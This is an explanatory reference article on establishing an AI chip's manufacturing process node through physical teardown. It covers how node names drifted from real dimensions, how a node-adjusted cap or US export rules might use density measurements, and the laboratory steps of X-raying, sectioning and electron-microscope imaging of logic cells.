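# Establishing an AI chip's process node by teardown

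## What a process node is and why a limit on AI chips might depend on it

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Each generation has a label such as "28 nm", "7 nm" or "5 nm", and a smaller number generally means that more transistors fit into the same area of silicon. Until the 1990s the label was an actual length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but today it is only a name, so analysts can't identify a 7 nm chip by finding a part that measures 7 nm. They instead do a teardown, in which they open a finished chip, measure the structures that repeat across it and compare the results with processes they already know. The node would matter to any limit on AI chips under which a square millimetre of advanced silicon counts for more than a square millimetre of older silicon.

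### The parts of a chip

A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon, the channel, from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain). A third terminal, the gate, sits against the channel and turns the current on or off. In the older planar design, the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon. In a FinFET, which Intel adopted in 2011, the channel is a thin upright fin that the gate covers on three sides. A designer who wants a FinFET to carry more current has to add whole fins under the same gate.

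Metal wires connect the transistors. They lie in layers above the silicon, more than a dozen in an advanced chip, which engineers number M0, M1, M2 and so on from the bottom up. The low layers have the finest wires and link transistors a few tens of nanometres apart, while the coarser wires in the high layers carry power and signals over longer distances.

Most of a processor's transistors are used for either logic, which does the calculating, or on-chip memory. Designers build logic out of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that all have the same height so that they line up in rows. The on-chip memory is mostly SRAM (static random-access memory), which stores each bit in a bitcell, usually made of six transistors. The same bitcell repeats thousands of times in a regular array. TechInsights, a commercial teardown company, estimates that logic takes up roughly half the area of a typical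 system-on-chip, the kind of processor found in a phone.

A die is a single piece of silicon. The package is the component around it that a person can pick up and solder to a board, and it may hold several dies. Samuel K. Moore's article *The Node Is Nonsense* describes an Intel product, the Stratix 10, in which smaller dies surround the processor die. Two of the smaller dies are memory chips. Intel (2021) announced packaging that combines dies from different nodes in one product, so a node is a property of a die rather than of the package.

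The company named on a chip's package often owns no factory. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025) describes Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom as "fabless", meaning that they design chips and pay others to make them. A company that manufactures other firms' designs is a foundry. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest, and SMIC is the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's recent phone processors.

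### One logic cell, from the fins upwards

For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones. TSMC makes the chip on N6, a refinement of its 7 nm process, N7.

Viewed from directly above, the fins in one of its logic cells are thin parallel lines running from left to right, two near the top edge of the cell and two near the bottom. The upper pair might form PMOS transistors and the lower pair NMOS transistors, the opposite electrical type, since logic needs both. The fin pitch, which is the distance from the centre of one fin to the centre of the next within a pair, is 34 nm.

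The gates are stripes that run from top to bottom, crossing the fins at right angles. Each stripe passes over both pairs of fins, so one gate controls both a PMOS and an NMOS transistor. The distance from one stripe to the next, called the gate pitch, is 57 nm. Engineers also call it contacted gate pitch (CGP) or contacted poly pitch (CPP). This distance has to fit the gate, the insulating spacers on its sides, and the metal contact that reaches down to the source or drain.

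The wiring comes next, starting with M0, which runs left to right, parallel to the fins. One wide M0 wire along the top edge of the cell and another along the bottom supply power, and N6 has room for four thinner wires between these two rails. M1 runs top to bottom, parallel to the gates. M2 runs left to right and passes over many cells in a row, joining them into larger circuits. A layer's metal pitch is the distance at which its parallel wires repeat, and for M2 in N6 it is nominally 40 nm.

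The N6 cell is 240 nm tall. Engineers often give this height in "tracks", where one track is one M2 wire pitch. N6's M2 pitch is 40 nm, so its cell is six tracks tall. A cell's width depends on what the cell does, but it is a whole number of gate pitches.

These two dimensions are enough for a rough estimate of density, without the length of the gate or the number in the node's name. A two-input NAND gate, one of the simplest logic cells, has four transistors. It needs two gate stripes plus one more gate pitch to isolate it from its neighbour, which makes it 171 nm wide and 240 nm tall. About 24 such cells fit into a square micrometre, so a square millimetre would hold about 97 million transistors. Moore gives a round figure of about 100 million for a 7 nm chip.

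### How the names came loose from the dimensions

For a long time, gate length was the main measure of a chip process. In a planar transistor, it is the distance between source and drain, and a shorter gate generally made a faster switch. The other measure was the half-pitch, which is half the repeat distance of the finest metal wires. Moore writes that the two were about the same size through the 1970s and 1980s, so one figure could stand for both. WikiChip's reference article *Technology Node* gives the example of Intel's 0.5 µm process, whose gates were 0.5 µm long.

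Each new node's name was about 0.7 times the previous one, as in the sequence 90 nm, 65 nm, 45 nm, 32 nm. The ratio comes from area. Shrinking both sides of a rectangle to 0.7 of their length reduces its area to 0.49 of the original, or about half, so twice as many transistors fit in the same space.

Gate length and half-pitch diverged in the 1990s. Processor makers wanted speed and shortened the gate aggressively, while makers of DRAM, a computer's main memory, wanted capacity and focused on the half-pitch, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Node By Any Other Name*. Intel's 0.25 µm process of 1997 already had 0.20 µm gates, and transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. By 2005, Semiconductor Engineering reports, Intel's "65 nm" process combined 32 nm gates with a half-pitch of 105 nm. Intel dates the divergence to 1997, but *Standard Node Trend* (Jones, 2017) shows gate lengths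 falling below the node names a few years earlier, from the 500 nm generation onwards.

The industry's official definition came from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a joint forecast by the chip industry associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. It defined a node as the smallest half-pitch of contacted metal lines on any product. In practice that product was DRAM, and ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) uses the term "the 90 nm DRAM half-pitch node". ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Executive Summary* (2009) left the term "technology node" out of its tables because flash memory, DRAM and processors were now shrinking at different rates and no single product set the pace. It also criticized press releases that claimed faster progress through the nodes without defining their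 criteria.

Meanwhile, gate length had nearly stopped shrinking. Intel reached 25 nm gates at its 45 nm node, and according to WikiChip, a shorter gate would have made a planar transistor worse. Density kept rising because the area of a cell depends on the pitches. Design & Reuse points out that once the source, channel and drain fit within one gate pitch, the length of the gate doesn't affect area. Manufacturers could therefore tighten the pitches without shortening the gate and offer a denser process under a smaller node number.

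Intel's 22 nm process, its first with FinFETs, had a gate length of 26 nm, a half-pitch of 40 nm and fins 8 nm wide, according to Moore, so none of these dimensions matched its name. The 40 nm half-pitch corresponds to a full pitch of 80 nm, which Cadence, a company that sells chip design software, describes as the finest pitch that the standard lithography of the time could print in a single exposure. The industry came to associate that pitch with the name "22 nm" through what Cadence calls an unspoken agreement.

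The same holds for "7 nm". In the Helio G99, the gate pitch is 57 nm, the finest wires repeat about every 40 nm and the fins repeat every 34 nm. Only the fin width is close to 7 nm. Ahmad and Wagner's figures for how rounded the fin tops are imply fins a little over 6 nm wide, but the name does not come from that dimension, just as "22 nm" did not come from the width of an 8 nm fin. Philip Wong, then TSMC's head of research, said in a 2019 talk that node numbers are now "just numbers, like car model numbers", according to Cutress's live notes, *Hot Chips 31 Keynote Day 2* (2019).

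### Three things people mean by "node"

The original definition of "process node" no longer applies, so people use the term for at least three different things, and a teardown can establish some of them better than others.

The maker's label for a process node is a commercial decision, and it can change even when the manufacturing process does not. In July 2021 Intel renamed its "10 nm Enhanced SuperFin" process "Intel 7", as TechPowerUp's *Intel Rebadges 10nm Enhanced SuperFin Node as "Intel 7"* (2021) reported. Examining the chips under a microscope could not have revealed the change. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Mark Bohr complained that some companies had moved to smaller node names with little or no gain in density. Bohr was an Intel executive writing about Intel's rivals, but the general point is widely accepted.

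"Node" can also mean one foundry's specific process, with its own manufacturing steps and design rules, such as TSMC's N7 or N6. Several of these processes may share a label. For example, analysts count three successive SMIC processes, which they call N+1, N+2 and N+3, and all three are called "7 nm". A specific process leaves physical traces in the die, so an analyst with good images and something to compare them with has a fair chance of recognising it.

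The last meaning is a class of comparable processes from different foundries, which this reference calls a node class. Ahmad and Wagner use the word this way when they describe both TSMC's N6 and SMIC's N+3 as "7 nm-class", although the two differ in their wiring and in how the factories print it. A class can also include processes with different labels. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* groups Intel's 10 nm process with the 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Jones plotted node names against the product of gate pitch, metal pitch and track count for many processes, then used the trend to calculate which name each process's dimensions would justify. Intel's "10 nm" came out at 8.3, TSMC's "7 nm" at 7.9 and that of the American foundry GlobalFoundries at 7.8. Jones was writing before the last two had reached the market, and GlobalFoundries gave up on its 7 nm process in 2018, so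 part of this agreement is between announced dimensions, not measured ones. Still, the three results differ by at most 0.5, while the labels differ by 3.

### Why a cap on AI chips might weigh silicon by node

Suppose an agreement limits each country's production of AI chips. If the limit counted chips, a manufacturer could get around it by making each chip bigger. Counting silicon area avoids that problem, but equal areas from different nodes hold very different numbers of transistors. A node-adjusted cap corrects for this by multiplying each unit of area, or each wafer, by a weight that reflects the transistor density of the process used to make it.

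In an invented example, process A packs 100 million transistors into a square millimetre and process B packs 50 million. The agreement gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.5, and it allows each country 1,000,000 weighted square millimetres a year. If each die is 500 mm², a country using process A may make 2,000 dies a year, each with room for 50 billion transistors. A country using process B may make 4,000, each with room for 25 billion. Either way, the total is 100 trillion transistors.

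Suppose the second country declares process B but actually uses process A. It makes 4,000 dies and its paperwork is in order, but it has twice the transistors that the agreement allows. A country under such a limit always has an incentive to declare an older node than the one it uses. The label doesn't prevent this, because the manufacturer chooses it. Somebody therefore has to establish the process, or at least its class, from the chips themselves, and a teardown is one way to do that.

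The weight is only a rough proxy for computing power, even when everyone agrees on the node, partly because transistor density varies within a process. An SRAM array in TSMC's 5 nm process has 286 million transistors per square millimetre, about twice the density of logic in the same process, so a designer who adds memory raises the transistor count without adding circuits that calculate.

Even within one process, a denser layout can be slower. *Standard Cell Library Design and Optimization Methodology for ASAP7 PDK* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2018) compares two layouts of the same small Arm processor in a 7 nm design kit meant for research. One used cells 7.5 tracks tall with up to three fins per transistor, and the other used cells 9 tracks tall with up to four. With the fuller of the paper's two cell libraries, the layout with taller cells met the timing needed to run at 1 GHz, and the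 one with shorter cells did not. The faster layout took up about 7% more cell area. A cap based on density alone would not account for that difference in speed.

How designers use the transistors also matters, probably more for AI chips than for most others. *AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that these chips run many identical calculations in parallel and use low-precision numbers, which take fewer transistors per calculation. A general-purpose processor of the same area, made with the same process, would count the same toward the cap but do far less AI work. Memory outside the processor die also limits performance. Moore describes the connection between processor and main memory as already a major bottleneck, so two packages with identical processor dies can differ in useful speed if one has slower memory.

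## Deciding what the test must establish: name, transistor type or density

A laboratory can't answer "Is this a 7 nm chip?" from a sample, because "7 nm" is a name that the maker chose. Whoever commissions the teardown first has to write a question about the silicon, precise enough that two laboratories with the same chip would give the same answer. They could ask "Do the logic transistors in the largest die have fins?" or "Is the gate pitch under 60 nm?", though the second question must also specify which die to measure and which part of it. A test could be based on the maker's label, the type of transistor, a threshold on one pitch or a calculated density, and these can classify the same chips differently.

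### Four candidate tests

If the test must establish the process's name, the laboratory can at best identify the specific process and look up what the maker calls it. Hard cases are common because one label can cover several processes, as SMIC's "7 nm" does. The maker can also change the result by renaming the process without changing the chip, as Intel did with "Intel 7".

The type of transistor is much easier to settle. The laboratory cuts through the channel and looks for a fin under the gate. Gate-all-around transistors, a newer design in which the gate surrounds the channel, also count as non-planar. Close cases are rare because a channel is either flat or not, and a designer can't make a FinFET process planar by drawing the circuit differently. But a designer can put a planar die and a FinFET die in the same package, so the question must be about a specific die.

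A test for fins gives the same result for processes with very different densities. Intel's 22 nm process and the "5 nm" chips of 2020 both have fins, but the finest wires repeat every 80 nm in the Intel process and, according to a figure quoted by EDACafe (2020), every 36 nm in the 2020 chips. The test would also give the same result for all three of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes.

A threshold on one pitch can separate FinFET processes from each other. The laboratory has to find the right layer and measure the spacing at which its gates or wires repeat. The processes that are hardest to separate have similar pitches. The M2 wires in TSMC's N6 have a nominal pitch of 40 nm, so a threshold of 38 nm to separate N6 from the 36 nm chips would leave a margin of 2 nm on either side, or about 5%.

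The wording of such a threshold matters as much as the measurement. EDACafe takes the 36 nm figure from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the ITRS. The IRDS halves the pitch, as the old definition of a node requires, and concludes that the industry was really in its "18 nm generation" in 2020. A rule for chips "below 16 nm" would therefore cover a 5 nm chip if the rule meant the node's name, but not if it meant half-pitch. Ahmad and Wagner's report takes its title from a similar puzzle, whether SMIC's 7 nm-class N+3 process has finer metal wires than Intel's far newer 18A.

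A maker can also design around a pitch threshold. The sample shows the pitch the designer used, which may be looser than the tightest the process allows. If a chip would fall just under the threshold, the designer could space out the wires in the tested layer and accept a somewhat larger die. Or the foundry could keep the tested pitch and shrink the cells in some other way. The second method will probably matter more over time. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) forecast that pitches would shrink more slowly and level off around 2028, and that changes in cell design would help reduce area.

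A calculated density is closest to what a node-adjusted cap is meant to count. To calculate it, the laboratory needs at least the gate pitch and the cell height, and must decide which cells are typical of the die. Some processes give nearly the same result. When Jones converted dimensions into equivalent node names, the planned 7 nm processes of TSMC and GlobalFoundries differed by only 0.1.

Designers can also shift density quite easily, because one process can offer short cells for compactness and taller ones for speed. Xu and colleagues laid out a processor with cells 7.5 tracks tall and again with cells 9 tracks tall. The taller cells lower the calculated density by a sixth if their widths stay the same. But the layout that used them took up only about 7% more cell area, presumably because stronger transistors let it use fewer or smaller cells. If a cap weighted each die's area by its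 measured density, the taller-cell version would have a weighted area about 11% smaller, even though it would be the faster of the two.

The effect in a commercial AI chip could be larger or smaller. A cap could remove the incentive if it were based on the densest logic cells that the process supports. The laboratory would then have to find such cells on the die, but the designer may not have used any.

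### How US export rules draw the line

US export controls combine the node's name with the type of transistor. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, set out the wording in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), often called the foundry due diligence rule.

Under this rule, a logic chip is an "advanced-node integrated circuit" if it has either a non-planar transistor architecture or a production "technology node" of 16/14 nm or less. Chips made on Intel's 22 nm FinFET process therefore count as advanced despite the process's name, and so would chips with flat transistors made on a process sold as 14 nm. The bureau uses this definition to restrict exports to factories that make such chips. It uses the same criteria for "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", a term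 it uses to determine which finished chips a foundry may ship.

The regulation's definition of "technology node" gives no measurable length. It refers to the "Node Range" figure in the 2016 edition of the IRDS, which is a chart of node labels. An inspector can check the non-planar condition directly with a microscope, but would have to identify the process to check the node condition. In practice, the non-planar condition decides most cases, since the big foundries' 16 nm and 14 nm processes use fins.

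The rules also use transistor type to calculate "performance density". The entry for AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote, starts from a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800. Performance density is the TPP divided by the "applicable die area", which includes the full area of every logic die made with a non-planar process and excludes planar dies.

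A chip falls into the stricter of the entry's two performance tiers if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 600 mm² of FinFET logic has a performance density of 6.7, which puts it in the stricter tier. If the designer adds another 100 mm² of FinFET logic that does no AI calculation, the density drops to 5.7 and the chip moves to the lower tier. Adding a 100 mm² planar die instead would leave the density at 6.7. The maker therefore gains from having silicon counted as advanced, which is the opposite of the incentive under a node-adjusted cap, so an inspector can't assume that makers always understate how advanced their process is.

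The Bureau of Industry and Security has already had trouble turning a label into a measurement. In October 2022 it defined advanced DRAM as having an "18 nm half-pitch" or below. In December 2024 it replaced that phrase with a memory cell area of 0.00194 µm² and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, both derived from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. The cell area is six times the square of 18 nm, the textbook geometry for a DRAM cell. About six weeks later, the bureau changed the limits to 0.0026 µm², a third larger, and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It explained that the roadmap's definition rested on a theoretical model and excluded some memory that the industry treated as 18 nm. Anyone who converts "7 nm" into a density cap could make the same mistake by relying on a roadmap instead of measured chips.

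### What the foundry can verify and an inspector can't

The due diligence rule is meant to control AI performance, but the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that foundries could not reliably check performance. A customer may misstate what a design can do. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to work out even with the file. A customer could also order a die just under a transistor limit and have a separate packaging company build it into something more powerful. The bureau therefore preferred metrics such as node, "which is immediately verifiable by the foundry".

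This is true because the foundry ran the process and knows which masks, recipes and production line made each wafer. An outside inspector has a chip and perhaps a declaration, and has to infer the process from the chip's structures. The bureau's reasoning also assumes that the foundry wants to comply. Under a cap on national production, the foundry may belong to the country whose declaration is in doubt, as SMIC would if the country were China. The inspector would then have to verify the foundry's records too.

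Based on these facts, the rule presumes that an applicable advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre product unless the foundry or packaging company exporting it can show otherwise. One way is to attest that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

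The company may estimate the count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This is density-weighted area, the same quantity that a node-adjusted cap would use. A die reaches the limit of 30 billion transistors at 300 mm² if the process is rated at 100 million per square millimetre, and at 600 mm² if it is rated at 50 million. The bureau acknowledges that the estimate may be far above the true count, but an upper bound is enough to clear a chip if it falls below the limit. For borderline cases, the company may count the transistors in the design file, which an outside inspector would not normally have.

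The rule gives no formula for calculating transistor density. In TSMC's 5 nm process, SRAM is about twice as dense as logic, so a die would reach 30 billion transistors at roughly 105 mm² using the SRAM density and 210 mm² using the logic density. A foundry can settle which formula to use with its regulator, but an agreement between rival states would need to specify it.

### Which of these rules are in force

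The presumption was in force in late November 2026. The law firm Miller Chevalier's survey, *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026), listed the due diligence rule as still in effect. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave some chip designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status, which makes the presumption easier to overcome.

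The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, tightened the presumption by removing some of the ways to overcome it for designers in restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the presumption as still applying to "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". The November rule also amended the part of the regulations containing the definitions, so an inspector should work from the current text rather than the January 2025 wording.

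TPP also remains in use. A January licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications to sell certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, if TPP is below 21,000 and memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Neither limit depends on node. For TPP, the rule cites the same technical note that defined applicable die area in 2025.

Whether TSMC accepts a Chinese customer's order can depend on the chip's node. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has a US licence. These customers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips if the chips don't use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC could previously clear certain Chinese designs by checking their computing power, but the new rule ended that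 option for the affected customers.

### Proposed replacements for node names

The industry has produced several alternatives to the label, and a teardown can measure most of what goes into them. Bohr's proposal of 2017 is a weighted density of logic transistors based on two common cells. One is the two-input NAND gate. The other is the scan flip-flop, a larger cell that holds one bit between clock ticks and includes extra circuitry for testing the chip:

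density = 0.6 × (transistors in NAND ÷ area of NAND) + 0.4 × (transistors in flip-flop ÷ area of flip-flop)

The weights reflect the mix of very small and very large cells in typical designs. Bohr explains why simpler measures fall short. Gate pitch times metal pitch ignores how the cells are designed. Gate pitch times cell height is better but still misses some finer design rules and the variety of cells in a library. Dividing a chip's total transistor count by its area isn't meaningful, because the result depends heavily on choices such as how much cache (on-chip memory) to include. The proportion of SRAM varies so much between chips that Bohr wanted makers to report SRAM cell size separately.

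Bohr also wrote that reverse-engineering firms "can readily verify the data". That holds for the NAND gate, whose area follows from the gate pitch and cell height, and for the SRAM cell, which repeats in large, regular arrays. The flip-flop takes more work because an analyst has to find one among the other cells and trace its circuit to count the transistors, or assume a typical layout.

In 2020 Philip Wong and colleagues proposed using three numbers: the densities of logic transistors, of bits in main memory, and of connections between the two. This suits AI chips, whose speed depends heavily on memory. An inspector could measure all three on a package that contains both processor and memory, but only the logic density on a bare processor die. But because the three numbers describe a whole system, two products with processor dies from the same process could score differently if one has better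 memory, which is awkward for a cap meant to weight the silicon.

The roadmap's notation, as Moore describes it, lists the gate pitch (G), the metal pitch (M) and the number of stacked tiers of transistors (T), so the "5 nm" generation becomes G48M36T1. TSMC's N6 would be G57M40T1, going by Ahmad and Wagner's figures. A laboratory can read all three values from the die without anyone having to agree on weights. But the notation leaves out cell height, so a process with cells six tracks tall and one with cells 7.5 tracks tall could have the same code but quite different densities.

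### A few wide bins or a continuous weight

The drafters of a cap can apply whichever quantity they choose in steps or on a sliding scale. If they use steps, they sort processes into a few wide bins and give every process in a bin the same weight. The laboratory then only has to determine which bin the sample belongs in, and the drafters can place the boundaries in gaps between known processes. The safest boundary is between planar and non-planar transistors.

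Wide bins catch chips that nobody was worried about. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that the US line at 16/14 nm, a decade-old generation, threatens supplies of chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A wide bin also gives an advantage to the densest process in it. If all FinFET silicon had the same weight, a country would get far more transistors from its allowance with a 5 nm process than with Intel's old 22 nm one.

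A continuous weight avoids both problems, but any error in measuring density changes the allowance. Density depends on gate pitch multiplied by cell height, so a 1.5% error in each can produce a total error of about 3%. Suppose a laboratory measures 76 million transistors per square millimetre, give or take 3%, and the cap again allows 1,000,000 weighted square millimetres a year, with a weight of 1 at 100 million. The country may then make about 2,630 dies of 500 mm², give or take about 80.

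Suppose the same cap uses two bins, with a weight of 1 above 75 million and 0.5 below. The measurement can't show which side of the line the process is on, so the allowance could be either 2,000 dies or 4,000. Bins need less precision than a continuous weight only when a process's density is well away from a boundary, and makers would have good reason to design right up to the boundaries.

A cap could instead list a fixed weight for each known process. The laboratory would then have to recognise the process, and a small error in measuring a pitch would no longer change the allowance. For a process not yet on the list, as SMIC's N+3 would have been when it first appeared, somebody would still have to measure the density.

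## Obtaining, opening and imaging the chip

To measure a new process or recognise one already on a list, a laboratory needs clear images of a few logic cells in the right die. Those cells lie beneath all of the die's wiring, inside a closed package. Most of the steps to reach them destroy part of the sample, so analysts try to learn what they can from each layer before removing it.

### Finding the right die in the package

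The laboratory first photographs the package and records its markings and where the chip came from. The markings are a useful lead but don't prove what is inside. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a survey of microSD cards that were all labeled Kingston 2 GB but differed widely in construction. Processor packages vary too. When Ahmad and Wagner obtained 16 GB versions of the package built around Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor, some contained Samsung memory and others memory from the Chinese maker CXMT. A teardown therefore establishes only what is in the chip that the laboratory opened, and anything it implies about other chips with the same marking is an inference.

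The next step is to X-ray the closed package. Silicon is nearly transparent to the kind of X-rays used at airports, so a single X-ray image shows the size of a die and the position of its connecting wires but little about its transistors, as Huang explains. X-ray computed tomography (CT) combines images from many angles into a three-dimensional model, which shows how the dies sit in the package. Ahmad and Wagner used CT to infer the dimensions of the CXMT memory dies. Commercial CT tools typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 µm (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026, *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*). That is fine enough to find a die but more than five times too coarse to resolve the 57 nm gate pitch of TSMC's N6.

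The X-ray helps the analyst decide where to open the package. In the Kirin 9030 package, two stacks of four memory dies sit above the processor, so grinding down from the top would reach memory first. A stack of thin, identical dies is usually memory, while a large single die is more likely to be a processor. If the package holds several large dies, the analyst has to look at their circuits to tell which one does the computing.

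Infrared photography can first show those circuits without cutting. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm. Many processors sit face down in their packages, with the back of the silicon exposed or covered only by a lid, so a camera can photograph the lowest wiring through the back of the die. Huang did this with infrared LEDs and consumer cameras with their infrared-blocking filters removed, whereas a scanning-laser instrument for similar work costs roughly a million dollars.

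Huang's images show blocks of memory and areas of logic, but the finest detail is about a micrometre across. Even in a 28 nm process, a nine-track logic cell is only 0.8 µm tall, so infrared imaging can't identify an advanced node. It could still help check that several samples have the same layout before the laboratory destroys one.

### Removing the package and choosing where to cut

The method for removing the package depends on its material. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering in *SoK* and found that most packages are plastic, which researchers usually dissolve with acid. Some advanced packages hold several dies under a metal lid, which the laboratory can mill away. Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hardware Reverse Engineering* that a sealing layer on the front of the die, often silicon dioxide, protects the circuits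 from the chemicals. They warn that a single scratch from dust in the laboratory can ruin a sample.

The analyst then photographs the bare die through an optical microscope to find large blocks of circuitry. Visible light can't resolve details much smaller than about 200 nm, so the photograph can't show the transistors or finest wires of a 7 nm-class chip, but the blocks are much larger. In the Kirin 9030, one 128 KiB array in the cache shared by the whole chip covers 0.0392 mm², or about 200 µm on each side, which is a thousand times the microscope's limit.

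Wiring often hides these blocks, because the top metal layers tend to form a regular grid that distributes power across the die. One solution is to photograph the die again after removing the metal. TechInsights' report on a cryptocurrency-mining chip, *MinerVa Semiconductor MINERVA7 Bitcoin ASIC SMIC N+1 7 nm FinFET*, includes die photographs at both the top metal layer and the gate level.

Once the blocks are labelled, the analyst can choose where to cut. Ahmad and Wagner cut through logic in the Kirin's processor cores and looked for other kinds of logic cell in its graphics unit. The graphics cut missed the logic and landed in the SRAM beside it, where rows with three fins of one electrical type and five of the other looked like an unusual logic library. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies materials, revealed the mistake.

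The chip's memory cell was 406 nm tall, while its logic cells were 228 nm tall. If the analysts had mistaken the memory cell's height for that of a logic cell, the calculated density would have been 44% too low.

### Why the laboratory makes two cuts at right angles

A cross-section shows the spacing of the lines it crosses. A line parallel to the cut appears as one long band, or doesn't appear if the cut passes beside it. Fins run at right angles to gates, and the lines in each wiring layer run at right angles to those in the next, so no single cut along either direction can show all of their spacings.

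A cut across the fins runs from the top edge of the N6 cell to the bottom, as seen from above. The cross-section shows the fins as a row of narrow upright walls, with the ends of the M0 wires just above them and the ends of the M2 wires higher up. The analyst can use this image to measure the pitch and shape of the fins, the pitches of the even-numbered metal layers, and the cell height, which is the distance from one wide power rail to the next.

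The other cut runs left to right, along the fins and across the gates. It shows the gates side by side, with the ends of the M1 and M3 wires above them, so the analyst can measure the gate pitch and the pitches of the odd-numbered metal layers. It can also show whether the metal contact to a gate lands directly above the transistor or off to one side, which affects how short a cell can be. Even a rough estimate of density needs both cuts, because the first gives the cell height and the second gives the gate pitch.

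Each image covers a tiny part of the die. Ahmad and Wagner's close-ups of logic cells are 562.5 nm wide, enough for about two cells stacked one above the other or ten gates side by side. The whole Kirin die is about 140 mm². Ahmad and Wagner sectioned all three types of processor core to reduce the risk of choosing an unusual spot, and found the same cell height in each.

TechInsights supplements its two perpendicular sections with bevels through the logic and the SRAM. A bevel is a surface ground at a shallow angle, so that successive layers appear side by side. Where the bevel passes through the transistors, it can show fins and gates from above in the same image, so the analyst can check both pitches. The upright sections are still needed to measure the height and profile of the fins.

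### Cutting and imaging the sections

The analyst prepares a section at an exact spot with a focused ion beam (FIB), a narrow beam of charged atoms that knocks material off a surface. In the usual method, the beam digs a trench on each side of the spot and leaves a thin wall between them. The analyst then cuts the wall free, attaches it to a holder and thins it further. The analyst can place a cut to within tens of nanometres, but that precision helps only if they know which circuit lies underneath.

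A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a fine beam of electrons across a surface and records the electrons that come back. Its resolution is a few nanometres, according to *New X-ray world record*, an article from the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre that develops X-ray imaging for chips. The electrons don't penetrate far, so the image shows only the surface, which may be the face of a cross-section or a layer that the analyst has exposed by etching or polishing. An SEM can show whether the transistors have fins and can resolve pitches of several tens of nanometres, but the width of a fin, around 6 nm, is close to its limit.

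Karadağ and colleagues report that researchers prefer to detect backscattered electrons when imaging wiring, because metal then stands out from the insulation around it. For gates, researchers detect secondary electrons, which reveal fine surface relief.

A transmission electron microscope (TEM) sends its beam through the sample, and the best instruments can resolve individual columns of atoms. Analysts use it to see the shape of the fins and the finest wires. From TEM images, Ahmad and Wagner estimated that the tops of the fins curve with a radius of about 2 nm in SMIC's N+3 and 2.8 nm in N6. They caution that such figures are approximate because they come from only a few cuts.

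This resolution requires a very thin sample. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* gives the electrons' maximum penetration depth as a few hundred nanometres. Advanced chips need even thinner slices, because a TEM image superimposes everything in the thickness of the slice. A 100 nm thick slice across the fins of an N6 chip, for example, would contain more than one full gate pitch, so a gate and the contact next to it would overlap in the image.

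Energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS) identifies the elements in a sample. When the microscope's electron beam strikes an atom, the atom may emit an X-ray with an energy characteristic of its element. The analyst can record these energies point by point to map where each element lies, distinguishing copper from tungsten, for example. The map is sharp to roughly a nanometre in a thin TEM slice but only to about a micrometre in a thick SEM sample, because the electrons spread out inside the thicker sample. EDS can help the analyst work out which structure a confusing image shows, as it did with the misplaced cut in the Kirin, but it doesn't give a density.

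### Time, cost and samples

There are few published figures for the time or price of each step in a teardown. Karadağ and colleagues describe the preparation and imaging tools as costing millions of dollars. SemiAnalysis had spent about a year and a half building its Oregon laboratory when it published the Kirin teardown.

Once a laboratory exists, imaging a few sections need not take long. Chipmakers use focused ion beams and electron microscopes to investigate defects in their own chips, and Fonseca and colleagues write that foundries need the results within about a day. An outside analyst with an unfamiliar chip would probably need longer, but the foundries' requirement suggests that the imaging for a node teardown takes days or weeks, not months.

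A teardown destroys at least one chip. Karadağ and colleagues note that analysts often begin by sacrificing a sample for a cross-section, which shows the materials and thicknesses of the layers. A laboratory that also wants to photograph the gate level across the whole die would probably use a second chip, because it has to strip off the wiring that the cross-sections are meant to show. It would be sensible to have a third as a spare in case of a scratch or a misplaced cut.

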